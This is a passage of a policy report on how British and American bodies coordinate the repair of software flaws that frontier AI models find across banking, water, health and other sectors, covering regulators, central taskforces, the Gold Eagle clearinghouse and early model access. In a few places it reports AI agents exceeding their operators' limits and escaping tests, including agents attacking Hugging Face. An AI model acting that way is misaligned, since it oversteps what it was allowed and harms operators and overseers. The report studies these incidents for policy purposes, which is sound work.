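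The forum's first findings appeared on 2 September in the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026). They concern the "harness", meaning the tools, data and controls that a firm puts around a model. Members had learned that access to a powerful model was not enough for a useful defence. The model needed information about the firm's systems to produce findings that engineers could act on, but that information created a new risk if somebody compromised the model or the harness. Firms were therefore exploring isolated test environments and considering which code and business areas the model should not access. They also saw benefits in using several agents that each looked for a different type of flaw and checked one another's results before a person saw them.

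Members also found that their ability to check and repair flaws could limit the benefit of finding more. Some suppliers had fewer engineers than the banks they served and could fall behind as discoveries increased. In a separate FCA review, firms also said that even after experts discarded many of a model's findings, the genuine flaws put considerable pressure on the teams that had to fix them.

The FCA review gives another reason to value regulators' knowledge of their industries. Firms reported that models could combine several minor flaws into a serious route of attack, so ranking each flaw separately by severity could put the wrong repairs first. Some firms had started to prioritise repairs by the service an attacker could disrupt. A supervisor who understands those services can check such a ranking, but a central official with only a severity score probably cannot.

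Both publications summarise what firms told the authorities, without saying how many firms had a problem or how many flaws they had found. They offer security teams useful advice and agree with the NCSC's view that repair is the bottleneck, but they do not show that the forum has made anyone safer.

### How the UK divides cyber duties among regulators

Outside finance, the main cyber security law is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Operators of essential services must manage the risks to their systems and report incidents that significantly disrupt the service within 72 hours. Twelve regulators enforce the rules, with fines of up to £17 million. Some services have separate authorities in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but the main responsibilities in England are as follows:

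| Service | Who regulates its cyber security |
|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | Ofgem, jointly with the energy department |
| Drinking water | The environment department, through the Drinking Water Inspectorate |
| Hospitals | The health department |
| Aviation | The Civil Aviation Authority, jointly with the transport department |
| Rail, roads and shipping | The transport department |
| Internet exchanges and domain names | Ofcom |
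| Cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces | The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator |
| Public telecoms networks | Ofcom, under separate telecoms law |
| Banking and finance | The Bank of England, PRA and FCA, under financial law |

The NCSC advises these regulators and receives information about incidents, but does not enforce the rules. Dividing enforcement by sector gives each operator a regulator that should understand its service. However, a flaw in one program could involve most of the bodies in the table, each responsible for only some of the affected organisations.

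The reporting duty gives little early warning because it depends on a disruption having occurred. A water company that discovers a dangerous flaw before anybody exploits it generally has no duty under these regulations to report it. Companies sometimes report more than they have to. The Record reported in late 2025 that the Drinking Water Inspectorate had received 15 reports from suppliers since the start of 2024, five of them about cyber attacks on systems outside the regulations' scope. Supporters can reasonably see this as a benefit of a long relationship between a regulator and its industry. But the other regulators would still have no duty to look for the same problem among their own operators. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would widen the reporting duties but keep the division by industry.

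The regulators do have something close to a common language in the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which sets out what good security should achieve. Regulators of essential services already use it to assess operators, and under the November proposals, financial firms would refer to it as well. If a water company and a bank describe their defences in the same terms, the NCSC can compare them more easily, and one regulator can more easily use another's work. However, the framework measures an organisation's general defences and does not show which organisations run the same vulnerable component.

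### Suppliers that serve several industries

Finance's regime for critical third parties best answers the complaint that a sector regulator can see only its own sector. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The regulators can then make rules for the supplier, demand information from it, investigate it and direct it to act, without having to work through its customers.

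A designated supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind its most important services to finance. It must also test whether those services would survive a severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and the financial firms affected. These duties now apply to the four cloud companies that the government designated in July 2026.

The legal duties cover only services to finance, but other industries may also benefit, because cloud companies use much of the same equipment and software for all their customers. If a financial regulator makes a cloud company improve the backup power at a data centre, a hospital whose records are in the same building will probably benefit too.

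Information and priority in recovery do not spread to other sectors as easily. A supplier that reports an incident to its banks under these rules has no matching duty to tell a water company. Financial law also restricts how the regulators disclose firms' confidential information, with some exceptions. If a cloud company has too few engineers to restore everyone at once, the Bank will want payments restored first, and no health official has equivalent powers to argue for hospitals.

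The regulators' heaviest sanction, a ban on serving financial firms, may not be very credible either, because banning one of the largest cloud companies would hurt the banks that depend on it. Regulators can also restrict a supplier's services to those firms or censure it publicly. Day-to-day supervision and the threat to a supplier's reputation are likely to matter more than a ban.

The regime has also been slow. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but the first designations came 18 months later. In the meantime, an AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Lloyds Banking Group and the UK tax authority on the same day. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* recommended speeding up the regime and assessing the main AI providers as well as cloud companies. The four designated suppliers all sell access to AI models, but they do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

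Financial firms have little control over the models they buy. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion between the financial authorities and industry about how suppliers could change a model at short notice while customers knew little about its design. Members thought this could cause problems at several firms at once. Designation could let regulators question a developer directly about such changes, but only for services important enough to threaten the financial system, so a model used mainly in hospitals would not qualify, however many patients depended on it.

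### What a hospital or a water company learns

Suppose a bank in the Bank of England's forum uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a database program that a hospital also runs. The hospital, which is not a member, can read the forum's published articles. These might help it organise its own search, but they would not mention the flaw. The hospital would probably learn about the flaw from the database supplier once a patch was ready.

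The NCSC could warn the hospital sooner. It is the only body in the forum with a technical role across all the affected industries, so much depends on whether the bank tells the NCSC and lets it pass the warning on. Banks have good reason to be careful, because an early warning to thousands of organisations could reach an attacker before the supplier finishes the patch. The hospital may therefore have to wait even if everyone in the forum behaves responsibly.

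Other industries have their own channels. NHS England sends urgent cyber alerts to health organisations. The energy industry has a cyber group within its emergency planning committee, and telecoms companies and the government plan together for network failures. Ofcom also runs TBEST, a scheme in which professional testers test telecoms companies by imitating the methods of real attackers. It is modelled on the Bank's CBEST. These arrangements show that other industries can adopt finance's methods.

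However, it isn't clear that any other sector has an equivalent of the frontier AI forum, where operators with access to the newest models compare what they have learned. Inviting hospitals or water companies to a similar forum would not be enough to make it work. Large banks have engineers who can build a harness and check its findings, but a small water company may have only one or two people responsible for all its cyber security, and would need somebody else to search for vulnerabilities.

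### Uneven expertise among regulators

The regulators differ too. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, drew on interviews with staff at regulators. It found significant gaps in the regulators' readiness for AI and recommended a shared pool of expertise. In 2024 the Commons science and technology committee called the £10 million that the government had offered to prepare regulators for AI "clearly insufficient".

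This evidence is old, and it concerns AI regulation in general rather than emergency repairs. Regulators have had time to hire people since, and good cyber inspectors may need little knowledge of AI to insist on a patch. But the problem is likely to persist in some form, because every regulator wants the same few specialists and the financial regulators can draw on fees from a wealthy industry. If each regulator leads alone, an operator's protection will depend partly on which industry it is in.

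Supporters would answer that a central taskforce does not create more specialists. It might even draw them into a group in London and leave regulators with nobody able to inspect a treatment works. They would prefer to have AISI and the NCSC lend experts to weaker regulators, and to copy what has worked in finance. Some exchange between industries has already begun. Ofcom has sent an observer to the AI Consortium, and the Bank invites institutions that it does not regulate to observe and advise on its stress tests.

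These are sensible ways to improve regulators, but they are slow, and they leave to chance whether anybody compares discoveries across industries in time. Even people inside finance can see the difficulty. Rees belonged to the AI Consortium when the government appointed her as an AI Champion, and Dhawan works at one of the country's largest banks. Both had access to the country's best-developed industry forums, and they still proposed a cross-sector taskforce.

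They did not propose to take powers away from regulators. Their position is compatible with regulators deciding how and when firms in their industries make repairs, and the case for sector leadership is strongest there. It is much weaker for the earlier task of recognising that a bank, a hospital and a water company have the same flaw, because no regulator in the table has the job of checking all three.

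## The case for a taskforce at the centre of government

A prime minister or president could have their own officials compare flaws across industries. These officials would work in the Cabinet Office or 10 Downing Street in Britain, and at the White House in the United States. They would gather what each regulator knows, decide which repairs come first and deal with the AI companies. Regulators could still supervise repairs in their own industries.

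Both governments set up central AI bodies in 2026. None was set up mainly to address vulnerabilities shared by several industries, but their design and early record give some idea of how a central taskforce would perform.

### What the centre can do that a regulator can't

A central team could ask every regulator which operators run a particular database program, then combine the answers. It could also use secret intelligence that most regulators never see. In November 2026 the NCSC said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). If officials learned that a hostile state was preparing such an attack, they would want to warn energy, telecoms and transport companies at the same time.

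Some AI incidents have no obvious regulator. In September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. An agent that escapes from a test might enter both a bank's network and a hospital's. The financial and health regulators would each see a break-in, but the cause would lie with a developer that neither supervises.

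The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, has proposed AI systems at the centre of government that would spot threats and simulate the effects of decisions, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). Departments would share data securely, and the government would keep a record of past decisions and their lessons. The proposal is about policymaking as a whole, but officials would need similar tools to predict how the failure of a cloud company would affect hospitals and payments. However, a single store of every industry's weak points would be very valuable to an attacker.

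The centre can also settle disputes between departments, such as whether a supplier's few engineers should go first to power stations or to hospitals. The NCSC can advise on the choice, but only a prime minister or a Cabinet committee can overrule a department. By convention, a Cabinet committee's decision binds every minister. It would also bind some of the cyber regulators, because in England the health, transport and environment departments regulate operators themselves. It would not bind the Bank of England, the FCA or Ofcom, which Parliament made independent of ministers.

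The Government Digital Service, which the UK set up in 2011 to modernise online public services, illustrates what central authority can achieve. Ball (2026) writes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that its early success depended on the Cabinet Office, whose backing allowed it to force changes on reluctant departments. In July 2026 Burnham moved the service to DCMS, which Ball describes as a department with little political weight. The example supports putting a taskforce at the centre if its main obstacle is other departments. It is much weaker evidence about private operators, since the digital service was changing the government's own websites.

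Lastly, the centre of government can reach the people who run AI companies. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November, and planned to call OpenAI's Sam Altman within days, according to 10 Downing Street. He asked what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were about the pace of progress. The head of a sector regulator, such as the Drinking Water Inspectorate, could not expect the same access. In Washington, Donald Trump persuaded the leaders of six technology companies to sign a safety accord at a single meeting in September.

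Access to executives doesn't guarantee that they will share what a taskforce needs. Downing Street described Burnham's questions but no commitments from the companies in reply, and the American accord is voluntary. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, AI companies disclosed a series of other incidents in which agents had escaped their limits, often weeks or months after they happened. According to CNA, they disclosed some only after independent researchers had found out. These delays show how much a taskforce might miss if it relied on goodwill, though some came before the autumn's meetings and calls, so they are not a fair test of whether leaders can get faster warnings.

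Ministers can also call on many industries at once. In April 2026 Liz Lloyd, the cyber minister, wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading British businesses about a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. Companies that sign must make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's Early Warning service and require their suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. The supplier requirement could improve basic security well beyond the companies that sign. However, the pledge does not commit them to fixing a particular flaw by a particular date, which is the kind of commitment an emergency would call for.

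### The taskforce that became AISI

Britain has already had one central AI taskforce that produced a lasting organisation. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The government said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would have the same agility and delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, which obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

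By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting quickly. In its first progress report, it described itself as a "startup inside government", according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023). Hogarth's team wanted public researchers to have resources comparable to those at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It hired people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations, and reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI. It said that by this measure the state's capacity had grown tenfold in 11 weeks.

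That figure is less impressive than it sounds, since it implies that the government started with only about five years of such experience. It also measures experience rather than results. Still, few public bodies have hired scarce specialists so fast. The Prime Minister's personal interest and the availability of money from the start probably helped.

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI's tests of frontier models are now among ministers' main sources of evidence about AI and cyber attacks. But Hogarth's team was mainly a research group that assessed models. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its success is good evidence that the centre of government can build expertise,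 but weak evidence that it can coordinate repairs, because the team did not have to persuade a hospital and a bank to install the same patch.

### The British bodies of 2026

The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which Burnham launched on 24 July, has a broader purpose and a less clear line of command than Hogarth's. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports to Burnham. According to the Cabinet Office, Narayan leads the Taskforce, but the Taskforce also reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service. The Taskforce and AISI both belong to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office.

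According to the launch announcement, the Taskforce would direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. The announcement focused mainly on economic growth and on using AI to transform public services, and did not mention cyber attacks or shared vulnerabilities. The government gave few other details of the remit, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). The Taskforce's work seemed to have widened by October, when the Cabinet Office announced measures against AI risks, called them first steps, and said that the Taskforce was leading the wider work.

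Promoting AI can conflict with guarding against its failures. Suppose the Taskforce has encouraged hospitals to adopt products built on a particular model, and AISI then finds that attackers can easily make the model leak patients' records. Officials with an adoption target may be slower to tell hospitals to switch those products off. It is still reasonable for them to send the warnings, since they know where public bodies use AI, provided that somebody without such a target decides when to do so.

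Like Hogarth's taskforce, the current one is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. The comparison is less helpful for vulnerabilities than for adoption. The Vaccine Taskforce had the money to sign contracts with several manufacturers before anyone knew whose vaccine would work. A government can buy some of what it needs against shared vulnerabilities, such as searches for flaws, emergency engineers and replacements for old equipment, but it can't buy a bank's decision to restart its payment system at an inconvenient time.

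The cross-government programme against cyber attacks, which Narayan announced in October, has a different leader, Dan Jarvis, the security minister at the Home Office. Narayan, Jarvis and Lloyd would also jointly direct the use of frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026). That project would have leaders in three departments, the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and DCMS. The government has published little about the programme's members, its budget or whom Jarvis consults when a flaw also affects private companies.

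Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee could bring these efforts together. Burnham will chair the committee, which will oversee the government's work on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Downing Street has asked it both to gain the benefits of AI and to manage the technology safely. The natural arrangement would be for the committee to set priorities, the Taskforce to carry out the AI strategy and Jarvis to run the cyber programme, but ministers have not publicly confirmed this. By early December, they had also not said which ministers would sit on the committee, how often it would meet or whether the NCSC would attend.

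How well the committee deals with shared vulnerabilities will depend heavily on who sits on it. The health, energy and transport secretaries are responsible for services that could fail together. A committee of the AI, business and culture ministers would mostly discuss technology policy. A committee of ministers also can't examine hundreds of flaws itself, so it would need a permanent group of officials to prepare options for it. The obvious candidates are the Taskforce, the NCSC and Jarvis's team.

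The centre at least has money to spend. The autumn Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Downing Street did not say how it would divide the money or which body would decide.

### From TRAINS to the Super Intelligence Force

The United States tried a more technical design first. In November 2024 Joe Biden's administration created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, chaired by the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's counterpart to AISI. The Commerce Department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's first members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National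 Institutes of Health. Homeland Security's representatives included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber agency.

The members of TRAINS were supposed to lend it experts and equipment, develop new ways of testing models and jointly attack models to find weaknesses. Their work would cover cyber security, critical infrastructure, and nuclear, chemical and biological risks. TRAINS was meant to study AI models and had no stated role in telling operators what to fix. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It isn't clear how active TRAINS has been since then or what its joint tests found.

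Trump's taskforce is more political. On 4 October 2026 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he had told the federal government to use instead of "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

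The White House released few details, so much of what is known about the force's charter comes from the press. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter covers AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water. This makes the force more like the cross-sector taskforce that Rees and Dhawan proposed than any of the British bodies are. Its members include the vice president, JD Vance, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The former AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

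The taskforce has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If that period began in October, the report is due in February 2027. Under its charter, the taskforce will reportedly also consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

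At its first meeting, in October, the taskforce agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early of such problems. It also planned a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that would include the Justice Department and the FTC, and asked the president's science and technology advisers for a report on the risks. NDTV, citing a White House account, reported that members did not discuss new laws or rules.

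The meeting on 12 November was more relevant to shared vulnerabilities. CNA reports that Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to tell the government about vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Legal protection might lead companies that are reluctant to admit a flaw to report it sooner.

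That discussion also showed that a taskforce can tell the president that companies need legal protection, but can't provide it. Companies' ability to share information about digital threats depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws. The act was due to expire in December 2026, and only Congress could renew it.

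The British and American bodies all rest on decisions by ministers or by a president and his officials, and none has its own Act of Parliament or Congress.

| Body | Who leads it | Known members | Money and staff | Deadline | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Taskforce (UK, 2023) | Ian Hogarth | Researchers, with outside advisers | £100 million at the start | None announced | Became AISI |
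| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce (UK, July 2026) | Lord Vallance as chair, Narayan as minister | Not announced | Not announced | None announced | None known on shared vulnerabilities |
| Cross-government cyber programme (UK, October 2026) | Dan Jarvis | Not announced | Not announced | None announced | None known |
| AI Cabinet Committee (UK, November 2026) | Andy Burnham | Not announced | Not announced | None announced | None known |
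| TRAINS (US, 2024) | US AI Safety Institute | Defence, energy, homeland security and health bodies | Experts and equipment from members | None announced | Unclear |
| Super Intelligence Force (US, October 2026) | Jay Clayton | Three vice chairs, Vance, Hegseth and others | Not announced | Report within 120 days | Plans for early warnings and reporting standards |

The most useful result so far came from the taskforce with the narrowest remit, its own budget and a specialist staff. This is only one case, and the newer bodies have had little time to produce results. But it suggests that a taskforce on shared vulnerabilities would do better with a few dozen engineers and a defined task than with a long list of senior members.

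### Where is the US cyber agency?

The day after Trump's announcement, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the new project. This was surprising because the group was supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure. CISA keeps a public list of the flaws that attackers are known to be using and can order civilian federal agencies to fix them. It also works with the companies that run power grids, pipelines and hospitals, though it usually can't order them to fix flaws.

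Without CISA, the taskforce could agree a policy without hearing whether operators can follow it. For example, its members might tell AI companies to send them warnings but not work out who would pass these on to several thousand water companies.

Companies may also be less willing to share an unpatched flaw with a group led by the head of US intelligence. American intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying, and a formal government process decides which ones to disclose. A company might reasonably fear that its report would enter that process. CISA, by contrast, has a purely defensive purpose. Britain has a similar problem because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, but the NCSC has spent a decade building relationships with companies.

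CISA's omission may be less serious than it first looked. Under the reported charter, the force must coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, so CISA may contribute through its parent department. Defenders of the force could also say that it exists to advise the president for a few months, while CISA continues its daily work. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also have many cyber experts.

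This defence works best if the taskforce limits itself to broad policy. It became less convincing in November, when members discussed how infrastructure companies should report vulnerabilities and attacks. That is close to CISA's usual work, and the agency would probably have to run whatever system they chose. The administration could largely answer the criticism by giving CISA a named seat, as TRAINS did in 2024.

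### A shortage of people who understand the problem

A central taskforce needs people who can read a technical report and explain it to a minister the same day. It would compete for them with regulators and AI companies, which can usually pay more. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, expects AI governance to develop through dialogue. He cites how the commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. His experience is relevant to supervising companies, but someone else will have to judge whether a flaw in a component shared by several industries is urgent.

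The British cabinet has a similar shortage. A Politico journalist described Narayan as the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander", according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. This was a joke, but Burnham told MPs that Narayan had raised his colleagues' understanding far above its level a few months earlier. If the government depends this heavily on one minister, it could lose much of its knowledge of AI in a reshuffle.

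Supporters of a central taskforce can argue that a shortage of specialists strengthens their case, because it would be wasteful for twelve cyber regulators to look for twelve separate teams. One central team could examine a flaw once and send the result to everyone. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which organises the defence of public bodies, has already done something similar. According to Infosecurity Magazine, staff at its internal events used frontier AI to search public-sector systems and found more than 400 software flaws, which the government then patched.

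That result is encouraging, but the government was searching its own systems and could arrange the repairs itself. A central team that found 400 flaws in privately run power stations would still need people in each company to fix them. Sharing specialists therefore helps most with finding flaws and judging their severity. A sensible taskforce would borrow some experts for the length of an emergency.

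### Too many groups

Existing groups remain when a government creates a central one. Ball found that AI policy was the most fragmented area after Burnham's reorganisation. The business department took on AI adoption and preparedness, DCMS took a unit that builds AI tools for government, and the new office at the centre took AISI. Ball couldn't tell how much of this Narayan would oversee from day to day. The October measures then gave cyber work to three ministers, and the Cabinet committee added another layer.

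Overlapping responsibilities slow the response to an emergency. If AISI finds a dangerous weakness in a widely used model, it could take the matter to the AI Taskforce, Jarvis's programme, the joint work with DCMS and the NCSC on AI agents, or Burnham's committee. Each might reasonably think another was in charge. Companies face the same problem. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people in the field would have to speak to three times as many officials and rebuild their relationships.

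Reorganisation also delays ordinary work. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball in July that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. In April the Cabinet Office had promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan in the summer, but by the end of November the publication date was 9 December. The change of prime minister might have delayed the plan even if Burnham had left every department unchanged, so the reorganisation explains at most part of the delay.

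The best reply is that overlap is an argument for a stronger centre. Coordination already looked weak before July, and a Cabinet committee chaired by the Prime Minister is the usual way to make overlapping bodies agree. Much of the disruption should also be temporary. Both points are fair, but they depend on the committee naming one official who takes the first call about a shared vulnerability and can summon everyone else. Burnham's government has not yet publicly named one.

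### When the leader loses interest

A central taskforce gets its authority from a prime minister or president, so it is strong only while that person cares about it. Burnham took office in July with other priorities, and AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him then, according to the Financial Times, as reported by The Week. He told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister a place in the Cabinet, but was now very relieved that he had done so. By then, AISI had written to him about the possibility that AI could outpace human control, and attackers had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Tom Ough argued in UnHerd that the Prime Minister came to take AI seriously only because of these events.

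A leader should change his mind when new evidence warrants it, and Burnham's interest has already produced a committee, money and calls to the heads of AI companies. But in a year or two, another crisis may take up his time. An operator's list of software goes out of date whenever someone replaces a system, so officials mapping how industries depend on one another would have to keep asking for information through long periods in which nothing went wrong. Busy departments answer such requests faster when they think the Prime Minister will notice.

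American critics make a similar complaint about the Super Intelligence Force. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another Democratic member, questioned whether it would provide real protection or just good publicity. Both belong to the party opposing the president, and the force had only just begun. But Trahan's concern about durability applies whatever the force achieves, because the president created it by announcement and can close it just as easily.

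Legislation would make a central body harder to abolish. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister joins. The headquarters can ask ministries and other public bodies for information and help. The act mainly encourages AI research and use, and it contains no penalties for companies. A similar law in Britain wouldn't let a taskforce order a water company to install a patch unless Parliament added that power.

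Money and staff can also make a taskforce last. Hogarth's team has survived under Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham, three prime ministers from two parties, because it became an institute with permanent work to do. DSIT lasted only about three years, even though it had a minister in the Cabinet. Supporters of a central taskforce should therefore probably worry less about its chair's seniority than about whether it has a budget and officials who will stay on after the next election.

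In 2025, the think tank Policy Exchange proposed another safeguard, an Office for Superintelligence modelled on the independent Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's financial forecasts. The new office would advise public bodies and audit how well prepared the government was, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. A council of AI ministers, one from each department, would draw up rolling five- and ten-year plans. Narayan endorsed Policy Exchange's report before he became a minister. Burnham's committee may resemble the council, depending on who joins it, but the government has not announced anything like the auditor. An auditor could not make ministers act, but it could tell Parliament if the committee had stopped meeting or nobody had updated the map of shared systems since the last attack.

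## The case for a standing exchange between AI developers and operators

A central taskforce would have to ask companies for most of the facts it needs. AI developers may learn of a flaw first, because they can search software with their newest models before anyone else has models as good, but operators have to install the fix. On this view, the government's main job is to run a permanent channel between the two, while other bodies handle strategy and penalties. Developers would report what their models found, and operators would explain which systems they run and what they can safely switch off. Officials would check the reports, combine duplicates and pass each one to whoever can write the fix.

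Duplicated searches are a practical problem. Suppose five banks each use a frontier model to search the same free software component for flaws. All five pay for the same search, and the volunteers who maintain the component receive five differently worded reports of one flaw. An exchange could ask one bank to search that component and give the other four different work. American industries have had centres for sharing warnings since the late 1990s, but most serve a single industry, so they don't stop a bank and a hospital from repeating each other's work.

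### Gold Eagle

The United States launched an exchange of this kind, which the White House named Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, six weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part. The Treasury had to consult CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president.

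The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate searches so that participants don't all scan for the same flaws, to find and confirm flaws, and to set priorities for repairs and help distribute patches. A senior official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would work on the repairs together (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

Reports differ on who manages Gold Eagle. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage it with contributions from other departments, whereas Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as managing it together. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*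 (2026). A company would want to know both before reporting a dangerous flaw.

The White House did not name the participants either. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said they included developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. SC Media expected Anthropic to join.

Gold Eagle mainly handles reports of flaws that AI has found. It checks them, removes duplicates and sends them to software suppliers through VINCE, an existing platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs and CISA uses for disclosure. People who find flaws by traditional means still report them directly to VINCE, and companies report actual attacks through other channels, according to Mondaq. Adding a sorting stage to an existing system probably helped Gold Eagle start quickly, but Gold Eagle cannot make a private company install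 a patch.

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws. As of early December, it does not appear to have published the number of flaws it has handled, the number that suppliers have fixed, or how long the repairs took. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but totals and average repair times would reveal little.

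Without those figures, it is hard to settle the doubts people raised in the summer. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts were asking whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed, rather than whether it could find more. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That help would still be worth having. In August CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" because AI was finding flaws faster than organisations could deal with them. The order, however, directs officials to look for grants for people developing AI tools that detect flaws, but includes no similar instruction about paying for repairs.

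### Early access to the models

Defenders gain most from a new model if they can use it before attackers have anything comparable. Some developers had set up programmes for this before the executive order. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about a dozen large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February, relies more on applications from security professionals and companies. Once they verify who they are, OpenAI relaxes some of the restrictions on what its models will do for them.

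Anthropic's approach gives the model to the people who can repair widely used software. If Microsoft finds and patches a flaw in Windows, a hospital can benefit even if it has never heard of Glasswing. Access is also easier to secure when few organizations have it. But Anthropic chose the members, and the partners it named at the launch included one bank and no hospital or utility. OpenAI's approach can reach many more defenders, including the consultants whom small operators hire. However, an identity check can't establish what somebody will do with a model, and criminals have more accounts to steal when more people have access.

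The executive order adds a stage of government access. The NSA's director uses classified tests to help decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases.

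The argument over 30 or 90 days concerned the government's head start. The gap between the release to trusted partners and the release to everyone else matters more to operators, and the order sets no minimum for it. If a power company gets a model one week before the public does, it might find some flaws, but its suppliers are unlikely to fix them before the public release.

The order also rules out compulsory licensing of new models, but the government has been more forceful in practice than that suggests. Gold reported that it placed an export control ban on Anthropic, later lifted it, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. A developer might therefore join the voluntary scheme partly to avoid harsher measures.

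### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Once a model has found a flaw, somebody has to decide whom to tell. The normal practice is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the supplier first, and others later, so that a fix exists before the weakness is widely known. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and writes down how to reproduce it.
2. The finder tells the supplier privately. If the supplier doesn't answer, a coordinator such as the team behind VINCE can help.
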